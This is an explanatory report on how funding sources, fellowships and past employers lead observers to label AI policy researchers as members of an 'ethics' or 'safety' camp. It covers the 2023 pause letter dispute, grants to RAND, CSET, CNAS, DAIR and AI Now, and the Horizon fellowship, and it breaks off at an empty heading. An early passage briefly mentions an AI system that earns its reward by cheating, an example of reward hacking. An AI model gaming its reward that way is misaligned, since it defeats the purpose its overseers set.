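# How funding sources and affiliations get AI policy researchers labelled as ethics or safety partisans

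## What are the AI ethics and AI safety camps, and who sorts researchers into them?

AI ethics and AI safety are two fields of research into the harm that artificial intelligence does or could do, and how to prevent it. Researchers in AI ethics mostly study harm that is already happening, such as biased decisions in hiring or policing, surveillance, bad conditions for the workers who label training data, and the concentration of power in a few companies. Researchers in AI safety mostly study how to prevent severe or catastrophic harm from more advanced systems, including the possibility that people lose control of them. Many people work mainly on AI policy, also called AI governance, which covers what laws, standards and public bodies should do about the technology. Critics, journalists and politicians often put these policy researchers in an "ethics camp" or a "safety camp", often based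 on who funded the work or where its author used to work, with little attention to its arguments. Some researchers also use these labels for themselves, while others get them from their opponents.

Both fields have older roots, but *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) says they took formal shape in the mid-2010s, when organisations began putting AI systems to practical use. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about machines more intelligent than people as a threat to human survival, and to the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which turned that worry into engineering problems such as a system that earns its reward by cheating. They trace AI ethics to critical theory and to science and technology studies, which examines how society and technology shape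 each other. Researchers from the two traditions can diagnose the same failure differently. If a hiring tool rejects women, a researcher trained in safety will tend to look for a badly specified objective, while one trained in ethics will tend to look for the old inequality that the tool has copied and spread.

### The pause letter

The quarrel became public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not. It raised the prospect of minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". More than 30,000 people eventually signed it.

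Within days, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. The four had co-written "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 critique of large language models that the letter cites in its first footnote. They objected that the letter steered attention to imagined risks and away from the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They called the institute "longtermist" and described longtermism, loosely the view that people in the far future count as much as people alive now, as a dangerous ideology. The institute's funding immediately became part of the dispute. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute. In the same article, Margaret Mitchell, one of the four,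 argued that the letter promoted a narrative that benefited the institute's supporters. By 31 March, the day of the reply, Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) had already divided the industry into groups.

The two texts overlap on policy more than the quarrel suggests. The signatories wanted new regulators, independent audits, legal liability for harm and watermarks on synthetic media. Gebru and colleagues wanted disclosure of training data and accountability for builders over what their systems produce, and they noted that they had proposed watermarking two years earlier. The two groups disagreed about which dangers justified the rules and who had the standing to ask for them. Gebru and colleagues also rejected the idea that society's only choice was how fast to run the AI race.

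### Two stereotypes

In *Views on AI aren’t binary — they’re plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) describe the picture of two camps that emerged in 2023 in order to argue against it. In this caricature, ethics researchers think that AI's harms are social in origin and that the excitement about AI is unjustified. They hold developers responsible for what they build and reject effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by evidence and calculation. The caricatured safety researchers fear human extinction, which they treat as a technical problem, and think the excitement is justified. They believe competition leaves developers limited choice, and they are motivated by effective altruism.

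Each stereotype combines half a dozen beliefs, and an observer who learns that someone holds one of them assumes the rest. Bristow and colleagues object mainly that real people combine beliefs in ways that fit no stereotype. For example, someone can think that AI will soon do most paid work, that talk of extinction is good publicity for AI companies, and that openly released models are dangerous. They add that the two camps leave out security professionals, open-source developers, regulators, accelerationists who want AI built faster, and the world outside the rich countries. Both the political left and the political right include people who take uncontrollable AI seriously and people who dismiss it.

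They think even the names are misleading. Defining "safety" as only the prevention of extinction excludes harms such as a wrongful arrest based on a biased system's output, and defining "ethics" as only bias and fairness excludes what people owe to future generations.

They acknowledge that the disagreement is real and trace it to different estimates of probability. People close to the safety stereotype expect that someone will eventually build autonomous systems nobody can control, while people close to the ethics stereotype think the chance of this in the foreseeable future is negligible. This difference leads to disputes about urgency, money and good faith. They also see a difference in values, between protecting the greatest number of people, including future generations, and first helping those who already carry the heaviest burdens.

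Their paper argues from examples, so it shows that mixed positions exist but not how common they are. That matters for labelling, because if nine in ten researchers fitted a stereotype, guessing from it would usually work. The stereotype does have some basis, since Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, found that most papers in each field ignore the other.

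### How it looked from inside

*On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) gives an insider's account of the bad feeling between the two camps. Olle Häggström, a mathematician by training, begins with Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing researcher who took leave in 2022 to work on safety at OpenAI. Aaronson had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant roughly the same thing, then discovered that the two communities "despise each other".

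Häggström sees the conflict as competition for attention and resources. In the literature, he found that demands for the other side to be quiet came overwhelmingly from ethics, though he had expected them from both sides. Ethics writers complained that safety was taking up too much of the available attention, while the safety researchers he spoke to hardly ever objected to ethics work. He then questions whether the supply of attention and resources is fixed. Alarm about advanced AI could draw more attention to AI's effects in general, and some of that could reach ethics. He cites two early studies that point this way, though he regards neither as conclusive. One found that ethics gained attention and resources in the months after the pause letter. The other was an experiment in which people became more willing to support work on present harms after reading about safety concerns.

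He also says that he has aspired to work in both fields, but that his heart and his intellectual contributions are mostly on the safety side. The asymmetry he describes has some outside support, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that outright rejection of the other field was rare everywhere but more common in ethics papers. This need not mean that one side is more hostile, since a group that already has a hearing has little reason to ask its rivals to be quiet. Bristow and colleagues record grievances from ethics researchers that barely figure in Häggström's essay: people who warned about algorithmic harm struggled for funding, and some suffered professionally for their warnings.

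Häggström's sharpest criticism is of arguments that judge researchers by the origins of their movement. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres had traced AI safety to a cluster of futurist movements, including effective altruism, that also fed accelerationism. On Häggström's reading, Torres concludes that even safety researchers who want to slow AI down cannot be trusted. Häggström thinks this is an unfair way to judge anybody. But a few pages earlier, he infers motive from affiliation himself. He finds some ethicists' counterarguments to extinction risk weak, so he attributes their dismissal of it to their politics, though he marks the passage as speculation.

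### Why policy work is hard to place

Governance scholars are hard to sort into either camp, because the tools they study serve both sets of concerns. In *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, Arnold and Toner (2024) propose several such tools. They want government agencies to have the staff and money to understand AI. They also want a proper science of measurement, since existing tests are unstandardised and marketing teams can easily cherry-pick them. Their other proposals are independent auditors, perhaps under a public body like the one that oversees the auditors of American listed companies, a public system for tracking AI incidents, as aviation has, and clear rules on who pays when AI does damage.

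An auditor with a legal right to inspect a model can check both whether it discriminates against job applicants and whether it helps people build weapons. A scholar who studies how to license such auditors may never reveal which of the two worries her more. Priorities show when someone has to decide what the auditor tests first, but much policy work stops well before that point. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh do see a difference of emphasis, with ethics papers mainly treating governance as a way to assign liability and keep developers accountable, and safety papers as a way to keep systems technically reliable throughout their life. Arnold and Toner, who argue for a truce, call the two sides "doomers" and, for lack of a better term, "ethicists".

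### The five markers

When the text does not settle the matter, observers turn to the author's biography. This report calls the facts they use markers, and the public placing of a researcher on the strength of them a label. Five markers do most of the work:

- **Funder:** observers assume that an organisation pays for views it likes.
- **Fellowship:** this is a paid place, often in a government office or a think tank, and observers ask who ran the programme and chose the fellows.
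- **Past employer:** time at an AI company or an advocacy group passes for a sign of lasting loyalty.
- **Vocabulary:** "existential risk" and "alignment" suggest safety, while "algorithmic harm" and "justice" suggest ethics.
- **Co-authors:** observers expect people to write with those they agree with.

All five markers are quick to check. Anyone can look up a grant in a minute, while reading a researcher's papers takes days. But relying on a marker can lead observers to place a researcher in a camp whose views the researcher does not hold.

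Effective altruism dates to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded a pledge to give at least a tenth of one's income to effective charities (Forlini, 2026, *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). Typical early causes were malaria and the welfare of farm animals. AI safety became a major cause later, particularly among the movement's longtermists, according to Scribner (2026) in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has ties to the movement and is a leading funder of safety and governance research. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Ethics research has no single comparable funder. Foundations that support many social causes, such as Ford and MacArthur, have funded a good deal of it, and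 AI companies have funded both kinds of research.

### Who applies the labels

Rival scholars have the most direct stake in how researchers are labelled. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe how research communities set their boundaries by deciding who does "real" safety or "serious" ethics, and which problems deserve funding. A label that sticks to a competitor can affect whether that person's work is taken seriously and funded.

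Sorting people into camps helps journalists orient readers who have never heard of them. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, says the debate is not a clash between two sides, then provides a guide to its factions. Such labels can conflict with how people describe themselves. A caption in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) described Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as someone considered a key figure in effective altruism's early days who now denies any link to the movement.

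Politicians can use the label to answer a policy without discussing it. Officials in the Trump administration attacked effective altruism by name in September 2026, which Forlini interprets as an attempt to discredit worry about AI before it leads to legislation. Campaigning writers can use the label to treat many groups as a single opponent. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an article in a Stanford student newspaper, Wang (2026) presents philanthropies, research non-profits, political committees and "EA-affiliated researchers" as one premeditated effort. A reader who accepts that description will take a researcher's case for slower development as further proof of coordination, whatever its merits.

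### Belonging and capture

People use these labels to make two different accusations. One is that a researcher belongs to a camp, which is a claim about beliefs. The other is capture, meaning that the research serves the interests of whoever pays for it. Gebru and colleagues made both in the same short statement, calling the Future of Life Institute longtermist and describing academics enjoying the AI boom as largely "financially beholden to Silicon Valley". Either accusation can be true without the other, since a researcher may sincerely hold a camp's beliefs without taking money from anyone, and a consultant may write what a client wants without believing it.

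In September 2026, American officials treated effective altruism as an obstacle to the AI industry. But by November, Williams (2026) was arguing in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement had grown too close to AI companies to restrain them.

Camp membership and capture also require different evidence. One can identify a researcher's camp by reading their work or asking them, but showing capture requires knowing what they would have concluded without the money, which nobody can observe directly. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) counts financial interests and competition among the causes of the divide between ethics and safety, but calls it simplistic to treat them as the only causes.

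Suppose nearly all the cooks at a vegetarian restaurant are vegetarians. The owner may hire people who already avoid meat, or only such people may apply. This is selection, where the job reflects the cooks' conviction but did not cause it. Or the cooks may have eaten meat when they arrived and stopped after a year of working there, which is influence. To tell the two apart, a diner would have to learn what each cook ate before taking the job. There may also be a cook who took the job because it was near home and still eats meat.

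## Does a philanthropic funder reveal what a researcher thinks?

Observers who guess a researcher's views from the funder assume that the funder has a known priority, that the institute takes the funder's money, and that the institute's staff therefore share the priority. Any of these assumptions can be wrong. How reliable the guess is depends on details that rarely appear in headlines, such as what the grant was for and how many other donors the institute has.

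### From a grant to a label

In October 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, which reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy had also given tens of millions of dollars to research institutes, including the large policy research organisation RAND, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank on defence and foreign policy. Politico said the funder had long focused on threats that future AI might pose to human survival, and that the fellows had close ties to a network pushing Washington to focus on those threats.

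Two academics connected the funding with belief. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, said of the network's members, "They're so organized, they're so homogenous in their ideology." Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, spoke of "planting various people in various places with appropriate funding".

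Politico had better evidence than a grant for a few people's views. Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, had recommended that Congress license advanced AI. His colleague Jeff Alstott had testified to a Senate panel about existential risk and had sent congressional staff a licensing proposal. Their proposals show what they think about licensing, and knowing the donor adds little. Politico also described both men as prominent in effective altruism, but did not report whether they describe themselves that way. Readers learned only who the donor was for most of the other researchers at the three institutes.

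Within days, Lazzaro's *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (2023) retold Politico's story for readers of a Fortune newsletter. It left out the separate non-profit that ran the fellowships, which Politico had named, and the denials Politico had printed from that non-profit and from Open Philanthropy. It presented the influence as covert and called the fellows "Open Philanthropy-funded", which turned a fact about who paid their salaries into a description of them.

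### What RAND, CSET and CNAS received

CSET depended on Open Philanthropy the most. Politico reported that Open Philanthropy granted the centre $55 million ahead of its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021, and that almost all of the centre's funding came from this one source. When CSET announced the second grant, it called Open Philanthropy its main funder and put its total funds for 2019 to 2025 at more than $100 million. CSET's *Funding Policy* still lists Open Philanthropy alone in the top band, for gifts of $10 million or more, and six donors in the next band, including Google.org, the Musk Foundation and the Hewlett Foundation. The top band has no upper limit, so the list can't show how much more Open Philanthropy gave than the others.

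RAND received $5.5 million in April 2023 for research on risks from advanced AI and $10 million the next month for biosecurity. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) records another $10.5 million that October and links to further gifts of $6 million, $5 million and $2.5 million. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, lists another $2.5 million from May 2025 in *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*. These gifts total $42 million.

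The gift of May 2025 was large for AI policy research but very small for RAND. RAND's *How We're Funded* lists revenue of $469.7 million in the 2025 financial year, from more than 380 funders. Federal agencies supplied about 71 per cent of it. The gift equals roughly half of one per cent of that year's revenue, though RAND doesn't publish what each donor gave in total.

However, RAND's total funding may be the wrong baseline for judging a donor's importance. RAND's Center on AI, Security, and Technology starts much of its research on its own initiative, with donor support. A donor who provides a very small share of RAND's funding could therefore matter a great deal to the centre, but RAND's funding page gives no separate figures for the centre.

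CNAS lies between the two. Open Philanthropy recommended $5,149,398 over three years for its work on AI policy and governance. Grantable's *Center for a New American Security Inc*, which compiles tax filings, shows $1,918,660 from Good Ventures in 2024 for the same purpose. Impala's *Center for a New American Security Inc* puts CNAS's budget that year at around $13.8 million, so the grant would have covered about 14 per cent of it. CNAS's list of supporters for the year to September 2025 places Coefficient Giving in the top band, at $500,000 or more. The only other supporters in that band are Amazon, the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman and the Pentagon's office for digital technology and AI.

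### What the institutes and the funder replied

The institutes told Politico that donors did not decide what they wrote. Tessa Baker of CSET said the centre had "complete and independent discretion" over its projects and recommendations. Jeffrey Hiday of RAND said that strict guidelines kept funders from influencing its analysis, and that researchers could and should discuss catastrophic risks alongside other effects of AI. Alexa Whaley of CNAS said the think tank took no institutional positions and accepted money from many sources, as long as the purpose fitted its mission.

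In its published policies, CNAS claims sole editorial control over its work and attributes the views in each publication to its authors alone. Under its own published policy, CSET keeps an internal register of its employees' outside interests, reviews it regularly and whenever a project starts, and can require a researcher to disclose an interest or withdraw from the work. RAND's *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation* includes a notice that its findings do not necessarily reflect the preferences of donors.

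These mostly answer the charge of capture. They hardly address the charge that researchers belong to a camp, because an institute could give its staff complete freedom and still employ only people who share the donor's worry. Baker came closer to addressing that second charge when she noted that some CSET researchers had emphasised the harm AI does now. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, addressed it directly when he said the grantees in AI policy included "many who don't particularly share our concerns around catastrophic risks". That contradicts Raji's description of the network as homogeneous. Neither of them gave a number, and Levine had an obvious interest in making the grantees sound varied.

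### Who pays for research on present harms

Observers could draw the same inference about institutes on the ethics side, such as the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), whose funders and research are closely matched. Timnit Gebru founded DAIR in December 2021, a year after what the institute calls her ouster from Google. DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021) named the Ford and MacArthur foundations, the Kapor Center and the Open Society Foundation as funders. Civic Tech Field Guide's *DAIR Institute* quotes a Washington Post report that these four and the Rockefeller Foundation gave $3.7 million. Rockefeller gave nearly $200,000 of that, according to its announcement *Grants to Black in AI and DAIR* (2022). Ford later added $1.1 million in core support for two years, recorded in *Code for Science and Society* (2023), which is named after the body that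 received the money.

The heads of these foundations stated their aims openly. Darren Walker of Ford wanted technology to "challenge inequality, foster inclusivity". John Palfrey of MacArthur wanted research on AI's harms that was "free from corporate constraints", and Allison Scott of the Kapor Center spoke of research to "drive advocacy in tech". An observer could correctly guess from these donors that DAIR's founder, Gebru, worries about discrimination, but would learn nothing new, because she had published her criticisms before the institute existed. The foundations had supported her earlier work and chose her for views she already held.

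The AI Now Institute studies surveillance, the power of large technology companies and the lack of public accountability. It relies on foundations and takes no money from corporate donors. It says that its grants are generally not tied to particular projects, and that it lets no funder dictate its subjects or findings. It shows its supporters only as logos, but the website InfluenceWatch lists them by name as of June 2024: Open Society, Ford, Mozilla, the Omidyar Network and Luminate. Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay, established the last two. InfluenceWatch also lists earlier funders, including MacArthur and two corporate donors of the kind the institute no longer accepts, Microsoft Research and the AI company DeepMind.

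Data & Society, which researches the social effects of data and automation, also began with corporate money. Its list of funders starts in 2013, with only Microsoft and Microsoft Research. By 2024 the list had sixteen names, including MacArthur, Omidyar, Open Society, the National Science Foundation and a technology ethics laboratory that IBM shares with the University of Notre Dame. Ford appears in nearly every year from 2014 to 2023. Data & Society gives no amounts, so readers can't tell whether any one foundation dominates. CSET and CNAS disclose more, because they group their donors by the size of their gifts.

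### Humanity AI

Several of these foundations have also acted together since October 2025. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* announced a five-year initiative by ten philanthropies. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists the members as the Doris Duke, Ford, Lumina, Kapor, MacArthur, Mellon, Mozilla and Packard foundations, the Omidyar Network and the Siegel Family Endowment. The initiative still had ten members in September 2026, according to Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals*.

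AP's *Foundations want to curb AI developers' influence with $500 million* (2025) introduced the coalition as an attempt to reduce wealthy developers' control over the technology. The coalition therefore has a declared priority, as Open Philanthropy does. It also funds all three institutes. Its first joint grants, in May 2026, gave $500,000 each to AI Now and DAIR, and $3 million to a project led by Data & Society on how communities can have a say in AI. Six of its ten members had taken part in an earlier joint effort, also of ten philanthropies, which the foundation described in *Philanthropies Launch New Initiative to Ensure AI Advances the Public Interest*. A critic could easily draw a map of this side like Politico's, with the coalition at its centre.

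The $500 million is a five-year commitment that also covers education, work and the arts, and only part of it passes through the joint fund. In *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People*, for instance, MacArthur announced grants of its own that it counts as aligned with the initiative. The joint grants announced in May came to a little over $18 million, including $10 million for a funding call that had not yet opened. The recipients were a mixed group. The Council on Foreign Relations, an old foreign policy think tank, got $500,000, as did the Partnership on AI, a forum where companies, academics and campaigners work together.

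### Who reads foundation money as partisan

Raji told Politico in 2023 that the civil rights groups and researchers worried about present harms were far outmatched in money and influence. In the same article, Politico reported that these groups, including Public Citizen, the Algorithmic Justice League and the American Civil Liberties Union, were "slowly building their own network" in Washington, but it did not report who paid for that network.

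The Capital Research Center, a conservative organisation that investigates non-profits, publishes InfluenceWatch, which lists AI Now's past and present funders. InfluenceWatch also has an entry on CNAS, which it calls "progressive" and describes as led by former Democratic officials and politicians. Politico treated CNAS as one of several think tanks with ties to Open Philanthropy. The descriptions differ because Politico was sorting by attitudes to AI risk and InfluenceWatch by party politics. Neither shows what a given researcher at CNAS thinks about AI.

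### Donors that fund both sides

The first step in inferring a researcher's views from a funder is to identify the funder's priority. This works best when the funder has one concern, but most of the foundations in question have many. The lists already cited, together with InfluenceWatch's figures for CNAS in 2020, show that several have funded institutes on both sides.

| Funder | RAND, CSET and CNAS | AI Now, DAIR and Data & Society |
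|---|---|---|
| Hewlett Foundation | RAND, CSET, CNAS | Data & Society |
| Open Society | CNAS | AI Now, DAIR, Data & Society |
| MacArthur Foundation | CNAS | AI Now, DAIR, Data & Society |
| Rockefeller Foundation | CSET | DAIR |
| Alfred P. Sloan Foundation | RAND, CSET | Data & Society |
| Patrick J. McGovern Foundation | CSET | Data & Society |

The grants in the table come from different years, and some were small. Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* (2024), for example, records a one-year grant of $275,000 to CSET. Even so, anyone who sorted researchers by Hewlett funding would have to put the staff of CSET and Data & Society in the same camp. RAND and Data & Society also both thank the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, but it passes on money for other donors, so that overlap shows nothing about anyone's priorities.

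Coefficient Giving is more predictable, at least in its AI programme. Its recent call for AI governance projects, *Request for Proposals*, sought work that helps to "mitigate catastrophic risks from advanced AI". Successful applicants presumably argued that their projects would do so. This is only modest evidence of what they think, because a project on auditing, for example, could qualify whether ethics or safety concerns had prompted it.

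Coefficient Giving also funds work unrelated to AI. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Research for Vermont* describes a grant of $103,000 for a report on marijuana legalisation. The Atlantic Council's *2025 honor roll of contributors* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving among the donors of $1 million or more, alongside the embassy of the United Arab Emirates and the US State Department. If funding revealed what researchers think, the Atlantic Council's researchers would share the concerns of all three. Observers avoid this absurd conclusion by choosing the one donor that fits what they already believe.

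### What the grant pays for

The second step, taking a donor's money, can mean different things depending on the type of grant. An institute may spend a restricted grant only on its stated purpose, while its managers decide how to spend an unrestricted one.

A restricted grant is informative about the people whose work it funds, and about hardly anyone else. The clearest case is a $116,744 grant that Open Philanthropy recommended to CNAS for projects on AI and security by one named researcher, Paul Scharre. The funder evidently thought his work worth paying for, but the grant doesn't show whether he shares its view of the danger. His published work is a better guide to that. The larger CNAS grant was for AI policy, so it is no evidence about the views of a colleague who studies sanctions or naval strategy.

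Unrestricted money reaches more people and is weaker evidence of what each of them thinks. Open Philanthropy left its 2023 gift of $10.5 million to Matheny's discretion. He divided it among a training programme in technology policy, RAND's graduate school, a new centre for research on China and a fund for research on emerging technology. Open Philanthropy filed the whole gift under "potential risks from advanced AI". A China specialist paid partly from it could therefore appear in a search for researchers with AI safety funding without ever having written about AI.

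The size of the institute also matters. Ford gives core support to DAIR, a small organisation whose declared mission, according to the grant record, is "research by and for the benefit of marginalized communities". People who join DAIR know its mission and probably agree with it, so an observer could guess their views from DAIR's description of itself without knowing that Ford funds it.

### Researchers who did not choose the donor

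The last step, inferring employees' beliefs from their institute's funding, is the weakest. Managers and fundraisers deal with donors, while most researchers just apply for a job. CSET had more than 50 full-time staff by its third year. An analyst hired because she reads Chinese or is good with large data sets had no part in getting the grant that paid her, and may never have thought much about it.

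A dominant donor makes the inference somewhat stronger. An institute that gets nearly all its money from one source would struggle to survive without it, so its leaders have a reason to hire people whose work the donor will value. Whether they do, and whether it changes findings, is a question about influence. But CSET's director at the time, Dewey Murdick, argued that the grant's long-term, flexible money let researchers choose the most important topics without having to keep producing short-term results for a series of sponsors. He was thanking his main funder when he said this, but the argument is plausible, since an institute that depends on a dozen small restricted grants may have less freedom than one with a single generous donor.

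CSET's output also includes work that the label would not predict. Zachary Arnold and Helen Toner, who both worked there, argued for a truce between the camps. One article can't show that the staff as a whole held varied views, but a reader who dismissed CSET's work because of its donor would have missed this argument for common ground.

A survey could show how much the funder reveals about a researcher's views if it compared grantees with similar researchers who had no such grant. Politico's article, the donor lists and the grant records contain no such comparison. Suppose that 70 per cent of researchers at institutes with Coefficient Giving money ranked catastrophic risk as their main concern. An observer would learn almost nothing from knowing the funder if 65 per cent of comparable researchers elsewhere said the same, but a good deal if only 20 per cent did. The two groups would also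 have to work on similar subjects, since someone who studies engineered pandemics is likely to worry about catastrophe whoever pays the salary.

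## Do policy fellowships select partisans or produce them?

A policy fellowship places a specialist in a government office or think tank, usually for a year or two, while an outside organisation pays the salary. Fellows apply to the sponsor themselves, unlike most think tank analysts, so a fellowship looks like better evidence of someone's beliefs than a grant to their employer. Critics of fellowships rarely say whether they suspect sponsors of choosing people who already share their views or of changing fellows' views.

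### How a fellowship works

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit, runs the fellowship at the centre of Politico's 2023 article. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) describes the terms for the 2027 intake. Applicants answer written questions, attend interviews and do a short paid work test. From January to March, successful applicants train part-time, mostly online, in how the federal government works and how to write a policy memo. In April and May they approach the offices and think tanks where they would like to work, while Horizon introduces them and helps them prepare for interviews. Most get several offers. Horizon then pays them $78,000 to $190,000 or more, depending on experience, and the host directs and supervises all their work.

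Selection happens three times: when people decide whether to apply, when Horizon chooses among the applicants, and when a host makes an offer. A senator who worries about engineered pandemics can pick a fellow who shares that worry, so a placement may reflect the senator's concerns as much as the sponsor's.

Congressional offices accept these fellows because they have few experts of their own. Irwin (2026) reported in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* that, as late as October 2026, apparently no member of the House directly employed anyone to work only on AI. Offices also routinely accept fellows in other fields. The U.S. Senate's *Congressional Fellowships and Internships* (2026) lists health policy fellows from the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation and others from a society for research on child development.

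Politico traced the legal basis to the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. According to *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, a guide from the federal personnel office (OPM), the programme allows temporary assignments between the federal government and universities, state governments and other eligible organisations. Under the regulations in the eCFR, an agency head can make an assignment for up to two years. To qualify, a non-profit must show that one of its main functions is offering services such as professional advice, research or education.

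That covers a fellow at the State Department, but the position in Congress is less clear. The Act's definition of a federal agency, in the text on GovInfo, names the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office but not members' offices or committees, though it lets the personnel office add similar legislative agencies. House Ethics Committee guidance allows private sponsors as long as the arrangement gives no "undue advantage to special interests". Members may choose their own fellows but should not give them duties that benefit the sponsor, even indirectly. TechCongress, a non-profit that places technologists in Congress, tells offices in its guide *How to host a fellow* that they need not consult any House or Senate body before making an offer.

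### The Horizon dispute

Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and director, had helped recruit staff at CSET, the Georgetown think tank. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy (*Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, 2023) that engineers who knew the technology well could not get into policy because they had no policy experience. Open Philanthropy agreed to house a trial fellowship and set aside nearly $3 million for the first class, which began work in 2022. Horizon then became a separate non-profit.

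In October 2023 *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators Chuck Schumer relied on for AI legislation as Senate majority leader, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licences for advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Other current and former fellows worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

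These fellows' influence on AI law is uncertain. Open Philanthropy wrote on a web page that fellows would be involved in "drafting legislation". But Young's office said its biosecurity fellow had little to do with AI policy, and an aide at the Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked mostly on a law about semiconductors and science funding. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether his fellow was helping with the licensing plan.

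Tim Stretton, who monitors Congress for the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest, or draft bills or brief lawmakers where their backers could gain. He thought Open Philanthropy's backers could gain, because it had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and Dustin Moskovitz, its main financier, had invested in Anthropic. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, objected that paying fellows through Horizon suggested an attempt to hide where the money came from. He asked readers to imagine a pro-Israel lobby funding foreign policy staff through a foundation that looked independent.

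Mike Levine replied for Open Philanthropy that even during the trial it "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement". He rejected the idea that financial interests motivated the organisation, its funders or its grantees. Zwetsloot said that the programme pursued no particular policy goals, did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks and did not steer fellows to particular offices. He told the Chronicle that Horizon refused money from donors who wanted to influence specific policy outcomes. Levine would not tell Politico how much Open Philanthropy had spent on fellows since the first grant, and Zwetsloot did not answer Politico's question about what share of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy.

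Zwetsloot also said that fellows held diverse views on existential risk. That answers the charge that they belonged to one camp, but not Stretton's objection. A fellow who thinks talk of human extinction is nonsense can still have a conflict of interest, because the conflict depends on what the funder could gain. Skaggs's suspicion of secrecy is harder to support, because Open Philanthropy had published the names of the first class and Horizon's website showed where fellows worked. However, a voter who called a senator's office would still have had no reason to know who paid the person answering questions about AI.

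Horizon's later funding is harder to trace. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable in 2024. Both pass on money from other donors, whose names may never become public. It also lists a grant from the Packard Foundation, one of the ten philanthropies in Humanity AI.

### The 2022 selection document

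Politico's only documentary evidence about selection was a Google document that Open Philanthropy last updated in August 2022. It said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the funder's interests in "global catastrophic risks and technology's long-term impacts". It also said the programme valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect candidates to "share any particular worldview or affiliation". By October 2023, Horizon's fellowship page no longer included this language.

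The first phrase contradicts the denials of screening less than it seems to, because people can be interested in a risk without thinking it likely. Someone who had spent years arguing that extinction fears were overblown could honestly claim an interest in extinction risk. The document also dates from when Open Philanthropy was still closely involved. Dropping the language could mean that Horizon recruited differently once it was independent, or only that it described itself differently.

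However, the wording could have skewed the intake without any screening. People who regard catastrophic risk as science fiction are less likely to apply to a programme that names it as the funder's interest. Where a programme advertises can have a similar effect. *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, a listing on an effective altruism opportunities board, puts the programme under "Global catastrophic risks". In its announcement to its own students, Binghamton University asked for knowledge of a technology and mentioned neither catastrophe nor any worldview. The board's readers are more likely than Binghamton's students to be worried about catastrophe already.

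Open Philanthropy listed fifteen people in the first class, ten working on AI and five on biosecurity. Ten went to think tanks, three to federal agencies and only two to Congress. Their backgrounds were mixed. Three had worked at institutes that study existential or long-term risks, such as Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Another three had worked on bias, algorithmic fairness or AI ethics, and one of these went to a project on equity in public technology at the Center for Democracy and Technology. Another had been an organiser for Data for Black Lives, one of the civil rights groups that Politico later described as building a network to rival Open Philanthropy's.

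Most of the other nine had backgrounds that pointed to neither camp, including a computational astrophysicist who had worked at the chipmaker Nvidia. Backgrounds are only a rough guide to beliefs, and fifteen people are too few for firm conclusions. But the backgrounds of most fellows in this class gave little support to the assumption that an Open Philanthropy fellow was worried about extinction.

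### A complaint from the right

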